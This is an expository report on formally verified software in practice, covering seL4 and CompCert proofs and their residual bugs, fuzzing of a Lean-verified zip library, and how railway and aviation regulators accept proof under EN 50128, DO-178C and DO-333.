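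At the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier, the whole project cost about $6.3 million. The *seL4* paper compares the cost of its approach with a rule of thumb that high-level security certification costs $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4. But *Proof Statistics* gives the rule as $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million. The claimed saving is very large by one figure and modest by the other, so a budget should not rely on it much.

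The project found defects at every stage:

| Stage | Found | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | About 250 changes to fix bugs in the two specifications | Missing checks on input, side effects that broke invariants, typing errors |
| Student projects and a port to x86, before the C proof began in earnest | 16 bugs in the C code | |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 144 bugs in the C code | Typing errors, misread specifications, code not updated after a change |

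In one of the 144 bugs, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code compared the result with zero. None of the bugs came from a flawed algorithm, because the earlier proof had already removed such flaws. Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The counts of 16 and 144 defects do not compare testing and proof fairly, because nobody had tested the C code systematically before the proof began. But the executable specification had been tested relatively well, and simple typing errors had survived there too.

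### What the proof assumes

The main assumptions in seL4's published list are these:

| Part | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as the model describes |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct starting state |
| Caches and address-translation hardware | The kernel manages them correctly, and doing so does not affect its behaviour |
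| Direct memory access | No device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Timing | Secrets do not leak through how long operations take |

Direct memory access lets a device such as a disk or network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make the device overwrite the kernel, so engineers must verify the driver or keep such devices out of the system.

The timing assumption applies only to confidentiality, and the developers know it is false. The proof covers information stored in the kernel but not timing, so it does not rule out attacks like Spectre.

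### Defects found since 2009

The seL4 Foundation looks after the kernel and publishes its security defects. The examples below come from *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Release | Defect | Affected configurations |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The kernel follows an empty pointer and crashes | Multicore Arm with virtual machines, unverified |
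| November 2025 | Faulty bookkeeping lets a program crash the kernel | x86 with virtual machines, unverified |
| July 2026 | A virtual machine and the program managing it can together run their own code inside the kernel | 64-bit x86 with virtual machines, unverified |
| July 2026 | A cache operation on unmapped memory crashes the kernel | 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations |
| July 2026 | One thread can overwrite a register value belonging to another | Arm in the mode for virtual machines, including verified configurations |

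The three defects in unverified configurations do not refute the proof, because no theorem covered that code. The cache defect is a better test of some critics' claim that such defects refute the proof, because it crashed a verified configuration and the 2009 paper had concluded that the kernel could never crash.

That conclusion depended partly on the assumption that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. On these Arm processors, cleaning the cache for a page that is no longer mapped causes a fault, and the kernel did not check for this. As with the row-hammer attack, the theorem still holds, but the model of the hardware was wrong. The defect, which the Foundation rated critical, was present in every earlier version. So the critics are right to reject the looser claim that a verified configuration cannot crash.

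The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. The Foundation has an obvious interest in this record, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so outsiders can look for a counterexample. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, release 17.0.0 fixed issues in unverified configurations after an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported a number of those issues.

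How much of seL4 has been verified depends on the configuration, so buyers should ask which one they are getting. *sel4 verification*, a 2024 presentation, counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and the proofs vary even among those. In the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, one 32-bit Arm board has proofs covering functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code and system start-up, while 64-bit x86 has a proof of functional correctness only.

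### The HACMS helicopter and other uses

The best-known trial of seL4 came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter around seL4. They put much of the existing software into separate partitions, without verifying all of it, and relied on the kernel to keep the partitions apart. A red team, whose job was to attack the system, received access to one partition and could not get out of it.

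A failed attack is weak evidence on its own, because a better team might have succeeded. But this one tested things the kernel proof assumes, such as the hardware and how engineers had assigned capabilities. It also shows that isolation has limits. An attacker who controls a partition can still misuse everything that partition is allowed to do, so a camera partition could send false pictures without violating any proven property.

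HACMS also put seL4 on autonomous US Army trucks. The company Neutrality is building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4. One of its engineers found and fixed the x86 defect of November 2025.

### Status in 2026

Much of the recent proof work comes from Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4's mixed-criticality configuration is functionally correct on RISC-V. In a car, this configuration could let safety-critical software share a processor with less important programs while the kernel limits how much processor time each can use. Work on the proof uncovered several of the defects fixed in the July release. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

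In August the company completed the confidentiality proof for the standard configuration on 64-bit Arm, following the functional correctness proof in 2024 and the integrity proof in 2025. Work on verified system start-up for 64-bit Arm has begun.

Multicore support is still limited. When several cores share one kernel, switching off interrupts on one core does not stop another from changing the same data, so the existing single-core proof does not apply. In April 2026, Proofcraft was still extending the proofs to a configuration that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy handles one call at a time, which lets the team build on the single-core proof.

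## Testing software that has already been proved correct

Astrée's results and most of seL4's proofs are about C code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. If the compiler makes a mistake, the machine code can do things that the proof about the C code ruled out. seL4's developers check for this by comparing each compiled kernel with its source. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved the compiler itself correct, and other researchers have since used years of computer time looking for bugs in it.

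### What CompCert's proof covers

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, calls the central property semantic preservation:

If the compiler turns a program S into assembly code C without reporting an error, and S has behaviour B, then C has behaviour B.

Assembly code is a readable form of machine code. A program's behaviour consists of whether it ends or runs forever, and all its inputs and outputs. When C allows a program several behaviours, for example by not specifying the order of some calculations, the compiler may choose any of them.

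The theorem is weaker than it may seem, since a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem also gives no guarantee for programs with undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for errors after which anything may happen, such as writing past the end of an array. CompCert might delete such a write, or keep it and let it overwrite something important. Users therefore need another method, such as Astrée, to show that their program has no undefined behaviour.

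CompCert translates a program in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. Its developers proved separately that each pass after parsing preserves the program's behaviour, so the chain of those passes does too. For some passes, they verified only a checker. Unverified code decides, for instance, which values to keep in the processor's registers, and the checker then accepts or rejects the result. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) reports that the proof has 100,000 lines and took six person-years, which comes to $1.5 million at the rate assumed earlier.

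### Proving one optimisation

Take this program:

```
x := 6
y := x * 7
print y
```

Because `x` is always 6 on the second line, an optimisation called constant propagation replaces that line with `y := 42`. To prove this safe, we first define when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. Here, both must be at the same line with the same values in their variables, and `x` must be 6 after the first line. We then show that whenever the old program takes a step, the new one can take a step with the same output and reach a matching state. On the second line, the old program multiplies `x` by 7 and the new one stores 42, so the results agree because `x` is 6.

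The compiler must do this multiplication exactly as the processor would. If it used unlimited integers, as Bentley's proof of binary search did, some products would differ from the processor's and the proof would fail.

Nothing uses `x` any more, so another pass can delete the first line. When the old program executes that line, the new one takes no step. The definition of matching has to be loosened to require agreement only on variables that the program will still use. Allowing the new program to take no step can also hide a compiler bug. Suppose the old program loops forever without printing anything, and a faulty compiler removes the loop's steps and leaves the new program stuck. Every step of the old program would still lead to a matching state, even though the new program does not run forever.

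Leroy rules this out with a measure. In the simplest case, the measure is a whole number that must decrease each time the new program takes no step. It cannot decrease forever, so the new program must eventually take one. In the example, the measure can be the number of deleted lines left before the next surviving line.

### Testing compilers with random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

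This works only if the program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. If a test program depended on any of them, its output could differ between two correct compilers. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code during generation and discards any that might be unsafe. It also adds checks to the program, such as one that forces an array index into range. The program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from its global variables.

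The method would miss a mistake that every compiler made, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 was greater than 255. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with optimisation switched off, which is a common precaution in safety-critical work.

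CompCert had bugs too. Six caused it to produce wrong code silently, and all six were in the unverified front end, which reads the C program. One affected this expression:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false. Leroy's team responded partly by extending the proof to more of C's rules for converting between types of number. Two other bugs occurred because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert generated a single instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that instruction has only a 16-bit field for the size. The assembler, the program that turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

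Yang and colleagues then tested the early 2011 development version of CompCert for the equivalent of about six years on one processor and found no case where it produced wrong code. They found wrong code from every other compiler they tested. The result is impressive because the proof covers CompCert's optimisations, and 49 of the 79 GCC bugs were in GCC's optimising middle section. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or requests for extra memory, so the experiment did not test how CompCert handles them.

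### Where CompCert's remaining bugs were

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything the proof assumes, in the official compiler and two variants. None of the known bugs were in the verified parts. A few were in the front end, but most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some instructions into simpler ones and prints them as text.

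| Fault | Place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Program used the size of the wrong variable | Front end | An array had three bytes instead of four |
| Multiply-and-add instruction printed with its inputs in the wrong order | Printing | Wrong result from a rarely used instruction |
| "Nand" printed as "and" in the variant CompCert-KVX | Printing | Wrong result for a rare pattern of code |
| Memory copy mishandled some choices of registers on four processor types | Expansion | Wrong code without any warning |
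| Some instructions overwrote registers that the specification listed as unchanged | Specification of the assembly language | Apparently none so far |

Testing with random programs exposed the "nand" fault. Systematic tests of each instruction would probably have caught it sooner, and Monniaux and Boulmé blame several of these bugs on the lack of such tests.

The last fault in the table is the most worrying for anyone who maintains verified software. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the affected registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that used them, proved it correct against the faulty specification, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

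The proof assistant caused no known trouble. Coq, now called Rocq, has had about one critical bug a year, but it is hard to accidentally use one to prove a false theorem without noticing. Monniaux and Boulmé think researchers pay too much attention to this part of the trusted base. They would rather see more tests that compare CompCert's model of each processor with the real processor.

### CompCert in nuclear plants and aircraft

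The faulty memory copy was in code that also caused slowdowns for Framatome, which uses CompCert for TELEPERM XS, a control system that can shut down a nuclear reactor. Engineers draw diagrams, and a tool turns them into C. A checker that shares no code with that tool compares the C with the diagrams before CompCert compiles it. The generated C makes long series of small memory copies, which CompCert did not optimise.

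*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a variant of CompCert that merges neighbouring copies and moves most of the expansion into the verified part. Only a simple translation, one instruction at a time, remains unverified, which makes the compiler easier to trust. In tests on 82 processors, the functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast once the generated code also listed its variables in a better order. Framatome has not yet put the variant into the product.

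MTU, which makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear plants, previously used a conventional compiler with optimisation switched off. Kästner and colleagues report that moving to CompCert, with optimisation on, lowered the worst-case processor load by about 28%. The move required only one change to the source code, although engineers had to write some interrupt handling in assembly code. To cover the gaps in CompCert's proof, MTU used Astrée to look for undefined behaviour, test suites to check the early stages of compilation, and Valex to compare the finished program with CompCert's assembly code.

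The 28% is a comparison with unoptimised code. CompCert optimises less than GCC or LLVM's C compiler, Clang, and *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) mentions that seL4 ran too slowly when compiled with CompCert. Heiser has given another reason for not using CompCert for seL4, which is that their proofs might interpret C slightly differently, leaving a gap between them even though both are correct.

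Avionics developers also tend to switch off most optimisation, so CompCert should suit them. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated it for the most critical class of flight-control code at Airbus. There is little public evidence that aircraft fly with code compiled by CompCert. The reseller Indes lists Airbus as deploying it in Toulouse, but for undisclosed projects.

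### Distributed systems and a compression library

Other verified software has failed in similar places. Fonseca and colleagues studied three distributed systems (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar), and every bug they found was outside the proved protocols, mostly in interface code. A specification can also omit a necessary guarantee without anyone noticing. MIT's set of lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* raises the question of whether a specification guarantees that each request takes effect at most once. Without that guarantee, a server could carry out a payment twice if the customer's computer lost the reply and sent the request again.

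A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems was that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Lean (2026) gives a newer version of the theorem that lets the caller choose the size limit. The theorem is useful but weaker than it sounds, because a program that copied its input in both directions would also satisfy it. That is why lean-zip also needs its separate proofs about the compression format. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, since the compressor would never produce them.

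The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to an AI agent. The agent used fuzzing, running the code on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but the agent found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

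One bug was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte archive whose contents were listed as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the stated size first.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory, using 64-bit arithmetic. If a file claims a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

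(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, so a file can overwrite other memory. This is the same kind of overflow as in Bentley's binary search, and it affected every version of Lean up to that point. A size check in the archive reader would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

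The clean result for lean-zip's own code is due partly to the proofs and partly to Lean itself, which prevents many memory errors even in unverified code. The fuzzing tools also mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed an output that was wrong but looked harmless.

### A test plan for verified software

These cases suggest that testers should concentrate on what the proof does not cover. They can start with a list of the proof's assumptions, such as the one seL4's developers publish, and test each one. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted parts into models of components, components without a model, and the tools that check proofs. The specification needs tests as well.

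| Edge of the proof | What to test | Example of a fault there |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Try cases with known answers, and look for a useless program that would also pass | A "compressor" that only copies |
| Code that reads input | Supply damaged files and false sizes | lean-zip's archive reader |
| Interface to the operating system | Simulate partial reads, lost messages, crashes and full disks | A server that crashed when a network read returned part of a request |
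| Model of the processor | Run each instruction on real hardware and compare the result with the model | CompCert's missing 16-bit limit |
| Code that produces output | Test every instruction and every special case | "Nand" printed as "and" |
| Runtime and libraries | Use the largest and smallest possible values | Lean's memory overflow |
| Verification tools | Plant errors in the program and confirm that the proof fails | Tools that could let incorrect programs pass |

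If time is short, testers should usually start with interface code. Most of the bugs in the distributed systems came from it, and most of those in CompCert came from the equivalent code at the end of the compiler. Testing the core of the proof checker can wait, but the tools around it should get some tests.

Testers should also run the whole product, because a test of one part can repeat the same wrong assumption as the proof. If another program does the same job, they can compare the two programs' outputs, as Csmith's users do. Such tests cost much less than a large proof. Yang and colleagues estimate that they spent less than $1,000 for each bug they found, including salaries and machines.

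Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute, is a poor guide to when to stop testing. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%, yet Csmith found dozens of bugs that the suite had missed. Low coverage can still reveal a gap in the tests, as it would have with ShardStore's oversized cache. The tests at the edges of the verified part also need to run again whenever that part changes, even if the new proof succeeds, because the new code may be the first to rely on an old assumption.

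## Getting proof accepted by railway and aircraft regulators

Intel needed only its own managers' agreement to drop tests from the Core i7 project. Makers of train and aircraft software need permission from an outside authority, which must accept their safety evidence before the public can travel. Since the 1990s, railway authorities have let proof replace unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Aircraft authorities also allow this, but few manufacturers seem to have done it.

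### A door interlock in B

The best-known railway proofs use the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced around 1990. Engineers start with an abstract description called a machine. They refine it in steps until a tool can translate it into a programming language, and they prove every step. This machine, in simplified notation, is meant to stop a train from moving with a door open:

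```
MACHINE      Doors
VARIABLES    moving, open
INVARIANT    open ⊆ DOORS  and  (moving = TRUE ⇒ open = ∅)
INITIALLY    moving := FALSE, open := ∅
OPERATIONS
  open_door(d)   =  if moving = FALSE then open := open ∪ {d}
  close_door(d)  =  open := open − {d}
  depart         =  if open = ∅ then moving := TRUE
  stop           =  moving := FALSE
```

Here `open` is the set of open doors and ∅ is the empty set. The invariant requires `open` to be empty whenever the train is moving.

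Atelier B, the method's tool, turns the machine into proof obligations, which are formulas that must be true if the machine is correct. The invariant must hold at the start, and if it holds before an operation, it must hold afterwards.

| Obligation | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| Start | The train is not moving |
| `open_door` | It changes something only if the train is not moving |
| `close_door` | If the train is moving, the set is already empty, and removing a door leaves it empty |
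| `depart` | The train starts moving only if the set is empty |
| `stop` | The train is no longer moving |

If an engineer left the test out of `open_door`, the tool would require a proof that `open ∪ {d}` is empty while the train is moving. No such proof exists, because the set contains `d`.

Now suppose a programmer decides to store only n, the number of open doors. The refinement needs a linking invariant, n = |open|, where |open| is the size of the set. The operations become:

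```
  open_door(d)   =  if moving = FALSE then n := n + 1
  close_door(d)  =  n := n − 1
  depart         =  if n = 0 then moving := TRUE
```

The obligation for `depart` is easy to prove, because n is 0 exactly when the set is empty. For `close_door`, the engineer must prove that n − 1 = |open − {d}|, which is false if door d was already shut. Suppose doors 1 and 2 are open and door 1 reports twice that it has closed. The count falls from 2 to 0, and the train can leave with door 2 open. Storing TRUE or FALSE for each door solves the problem, since storing FALSE twice has the same effect as storing it once.

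These proofs are about variables. Whether `open` matches the real doors depends on sensors and wiring, which the machine leaves out.

### Paris line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, turned to formal methods in the 1980s after growing concerned about the safety software in SACEM, a new system for controlling train speeds on the suburban line RER A. The software was already written and had more than 60,000 lines. RATP had Abrial help model the code in Z, an earlier specification language. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before passengers used the system in 1989.

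RATP then asked for B on line 14, its first driverless metro line. The method had only a prototype tool, and RATP, the French railways and the research institute INRETS ran a five-year, €3 million programme to strengthen it, according to Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021). The line opened in October 1998. A driverless shuttle at Roissy airport followed several years later.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
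|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of generated Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Time people spent on those | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

The figures come from *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) and *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014). Other counts differ; Bonvoisin, for instance, gives 150,000 lines of Ada for line 14.

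On both projects, people completed a little over 300 proofs a month, or about 15 per working day, so the saving at Roissy came from better automation rather than faster work. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) describes the tools Siemens had built by the time of the Roissy project, which did much of the refinement automatically. At the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier, the interactive proofs for line 14 cost about $150,000, not counting the much larger job of writing the models.

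Both projects skipped unit tests on the safety-critical code but kept integration and whole-system tests. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, write that nobody found a bug in line 14's proved software after the proof was complete, either in those tests or in service. They work for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B, but an official at RATP, the customer, also praised the software, saying in 1998 that it was "almost perfect the first time" (quoted in ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, 2024).

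The 1998 software is no longer running, though ClearSy's statement can also be read as claiming that it is. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* says a newer system replaced it and entered service on 26 February 2024. The original software's record therefore covers about 25 years at most.

### What the railway standard accepts

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, has recommended formal methods since its first edition in 2001. It grades software by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and lists formal methods as "highly recommended" for SIL 3 and SIL 4. According to ter Beek and colleagues, these two levels correspond to dangerous failure rates between one per ten million hours and one per billion hours. A supplier that leaves out a highly recommended technique must justify what it does instead.

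No service record can confirm the stricter figure. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A hundred trains running day and night for 25 years would provide about 22 million. Authorities must therefore judge how the supplier built the software, whether or not the supplier used proof, so proof has a better chance of being accepted than it would if testing could confirm the failure rate.

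Assessors still have to examine the proof. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical automatic train-protection program with 23,000 proof obligations, 83% of which the tool proved automatically. Engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help it prove the rest. The tool could prove 85% of these rules automatically, and people had to prove the other 450 or so by hand. A false rule could let the tool accept a false obligation, so the rules belong to the trusted computing base. Atelier B now produces a report on them for the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe.

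French rules have required an independent safety assessor for urban railways since 2002, and RATP also makes its own assessment. Since 2010, RATP has translated suppliers' finished code into a formal model and proved safety properties of that model, even if the supplier never used formal methods. This work can run alongside the supplier's tests and has revealed unsafe scenarios that nobody expected. Customers who cannot dictate how suppliers write software will probably find this easier than requiring the B method.

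### Later lines and system-level proofs

Leuschel (2024) notes in *Programming in B* that Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, including Paris line 4. Alstom uses B in a product that runs on about 100 lines. B also suits much smaller programs. *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors* (2023) describes door controllers developed in B that French authorities approved.

Siemens's system for New York's Canarsie line had to handle equipped and unequipped trains on the same tracks. By Mentré's staffing figures, the work took 55 person-months, or about $1.1 million at the rate used above. Formalising the requirements took 28 person-months, and refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took nine each. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the Siemens team concluded that the whole development, including certification, cost less than a conventional one. However,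 the supplier was judging its own project, and nobody built the same system conventionally to compare the costs.

Proof can become expensive as projects grow. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a controller with 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations, and calls proof a substantial part of the cost of such projects.

A program can also match its specification and still fail to keep trains apart. Alstom proved that one of its controllers followed its algorithm, but not that the algorithm was safe. Engineers later used Event-B, an extension of B for whole systems, to connect the controller's calculations with the actual positions of trains.

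New York City Transit commissioned a proof of this kind for the Flushing line, where Thales was installing a new control system. Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *System level formal verification*, describe how ClearSy's team gave each train a protection zone. The team proved that:

1. Each train is inside its zone and can stay there using its own brakes.
2. Zones never overlap.
3. A zone contains only locked switches and no obstacle other than the train.

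If all three hold, trains can't collide or derail on a loose switch. A separate proof covers speeding. The team modelled details such as pulse counts from wheel sensors and the effect of slopes on braking, but did not review the program code or the relay diagrams of the signalling equipment.

Sabatier and Burdy illustrate the method with the example of a controller cancelling a train's route. No train should be on an unlocked route, so the signal turns red and, if a train is close, the switches beyond the signal stay locked for a fixed delay. A train that is far enough away when the signal changes stops in front of it. A nearer train stops before the delay ends, and if it has passed the signal by then, a detector keeps the route locked.

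This reasoning assumes that the driver can see the signal until the detector takes over. On real track, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly earlier, and the detector begins slightly later. If a train is standing in that gap, it goes undetected and its driver can't see the red light. The switches may unlock, and the train may then drive onto them.

The main product of the Flushing work was a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which defines each assumption and identifies who can check it. About half of the effort went into working with the designers to find the right argument, a third into writing and proving the B models, and a sixth into proofreading and documents. The mathematics was mostly simple, but it was useful because it exposed any assumption that people had left vague. Lecomte and colleagues report that reusing the models halved the effort on a second New York project.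 ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020) adds that the independent safety assessor, Battelle, later hired ClearSy to continue the work on the Culver test track.

### Wrong data and unfamiliar notation

Proved software can still fail because of its configuration data, such as track layouts and speed limits. In December 2019 a French high-speed train crossed a switch at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. The signalling system had displayed 170. Investigators traced the fault to a data error that earlier checks had missed, according to ter Beek and colleagues.

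Engineers can write rules for such data in B and have a tool check every item. Checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand used to take more than six months, but the tool takes minutes once someone has written the rules. When Siemens first tried its tool on data containing three deliberate errors, the tool found all three and one genuine error. This is the easiest use of B to introduce because engineers don't have to change how they write software.

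RATP also tried B on interlockings, the systems that set switches and signals so that trains' routes cannot conflict. It rejected B because the notation was too unfamiliar to signalling engineers and no interlocking supplier used it. RATP turned to model checking instead, running it in parallel with traditional tests on line 3bis in 2009 and then adopting it on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. A parallel trial costs more than either method alone, but it lets an assessor compare the two directly before the operator drops any tests.

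### DO-178C and structural coverage

Aircraft authorities judge software mainly by DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in December 2011. It sets objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements, and the number of objectives depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
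|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The last column describes structural coverage, the standard's version of code coverage. Engineers must derive their tests from the requirements, then look for code the tests did not run. A gap may mean a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that no requirement calls for.

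The rule for Level A is modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose an aircraft may extend its spoilers if its wheels are on the ground and its throttles are idle, or if a maintenance override is on. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Wheels on ground | Throttles idle | Override on | Spoilers may extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
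| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the throttles, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override. The two tests in each pair give different results, so each condition can change the result on its own.

### What DO-333 lets an applicant claim

A proof is made without running the program, so there is no structural coverage to measure. RTCA's supplement on formal methods, DO-333, sets out what an applicant must show instead. The group that drafted it included engineers from Airbus, NASA and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Joyce (2011) says in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the group wanted evidence "at least as good as" that of a conventional approach.

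Four objectives take the place of coverage:

| The applicant must show that | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The proof covers each requirement completely | The proof leaves out negative speeds |
| The set of requirements is complete | A rule demands an alarm below 500 feet, but no rule forbids one at 10,000 |
| Data flows only where it should | A display function changes a value that the autopilot reads |
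| The program contains no unexplained code | An old test routine remains in the product |

Showing that the requirements are complete is often hard, because a proof can succeed without any sign that one is missing. In testing, by contrast, code that the tests never run leaves a visible gap.

The applicant must also justify the method. Its notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, which rules out tools that can miss errors, such as Facebook's Infer. The applicant must describe and justify every assumption, including those about the processor and the range of each input.

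If the proof is about source code, the applicant must show that compiling the code preserves the proven property. Some tests on the real hardware are also still required.

### Unit proof at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus used proof in this way before DO-333 existed. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues date the company's industrial use of formal tools from 2001. Airbus used one of these tools, Caveat, to replace unit tests with unit proofs on some of the A380's most critical software.

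A unit proof is a deductive proof that one C function meets its requirements. For example, a function may have to limit a command to between −10 and 10 degrees, returning the input if it is within that range and the nearest limit otherwise. Unit tests might try −11, −10, 0, 10 and 11, whereas the proof covers every input. Airbus uses Astrée separately to rule out run-time errors.

Dassault Aviation concentrated on replacing robustness tests, which check how flight-control software copes with abnormal inputs. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that replacing tests with proof was cost-effective for both Dassault and Airbus. The savings came largely from maintenance, because after a change engineers could repeat proofs faster than tests. A manufacturer that certifies a program once and seldom changes it should therefore expect to save less. People from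 both companies and from AdaCore, which sells verification tools, helped write the paper, and it gives no percentage saving that another company could use in its budget.

Bernardi and colleagues cite a 12% improvement in the worst-case running time of some Airbus software compiled with CompCert. This figure measures the program's speed, not the cost of certifying it.

### Why use has stayed narrow

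Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of selling formal methods that companies adopt them because a standard or a customer requires them, or because they make some task about ten times faster. The customer required them for Line 14, and they cut data validation from months to minutes.

Aircraft makers have had weaker reasons to use proof. DO-333 permits proof but doesn't require it, airlines rarely specify how a supplier should verify code, and the savings at Airbus and Dassault came gradually. Proof could save a lot, because verification accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software. But manufacturers have spent much of that money on test equipment, procedures and trained staff, which they would still need for any tests that proof didn't replace. A project that replaces only a few tests may therefore pay for both proof and testing.

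Wiels explains in *Formal Methods in Aerospace* that a manufacturer negotiates with the authorities throughout development, separately for each aircraft. Airbus's experience makes its next negotiation easier, but another company may still have to persuade officials who have never assessed a proof.

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes a task awarded to Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to supply some of the missing examples. NASA expected applicants to need more guidance than the supplement offered. Cofer and Miller (2014) apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system, and match the results to certification objectives. The system is realistic, but the exercise was a demonstration and did not go through certification.

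The tools need approval as well. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, and is stricter when a fault in the tool could put an error into the aircraft's software than when it could only hide one. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* notes that formal tools had rarely been qualified. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA therefore paid for simulated qualifications of the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk. The case studies also cover Kind 2, another model checker. Qualification work is hard to share, because an applicant qualifies a tool for a particular use, and a new version may need new evidence.

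Railways have similar rules but have found ways to rely less on any one tool. Some suppliers check configuration data with two independent tools, so a fault in one tool is less likely to hide an error. Line 14 used Atelier B long before the tool received its own certificate in 2024.

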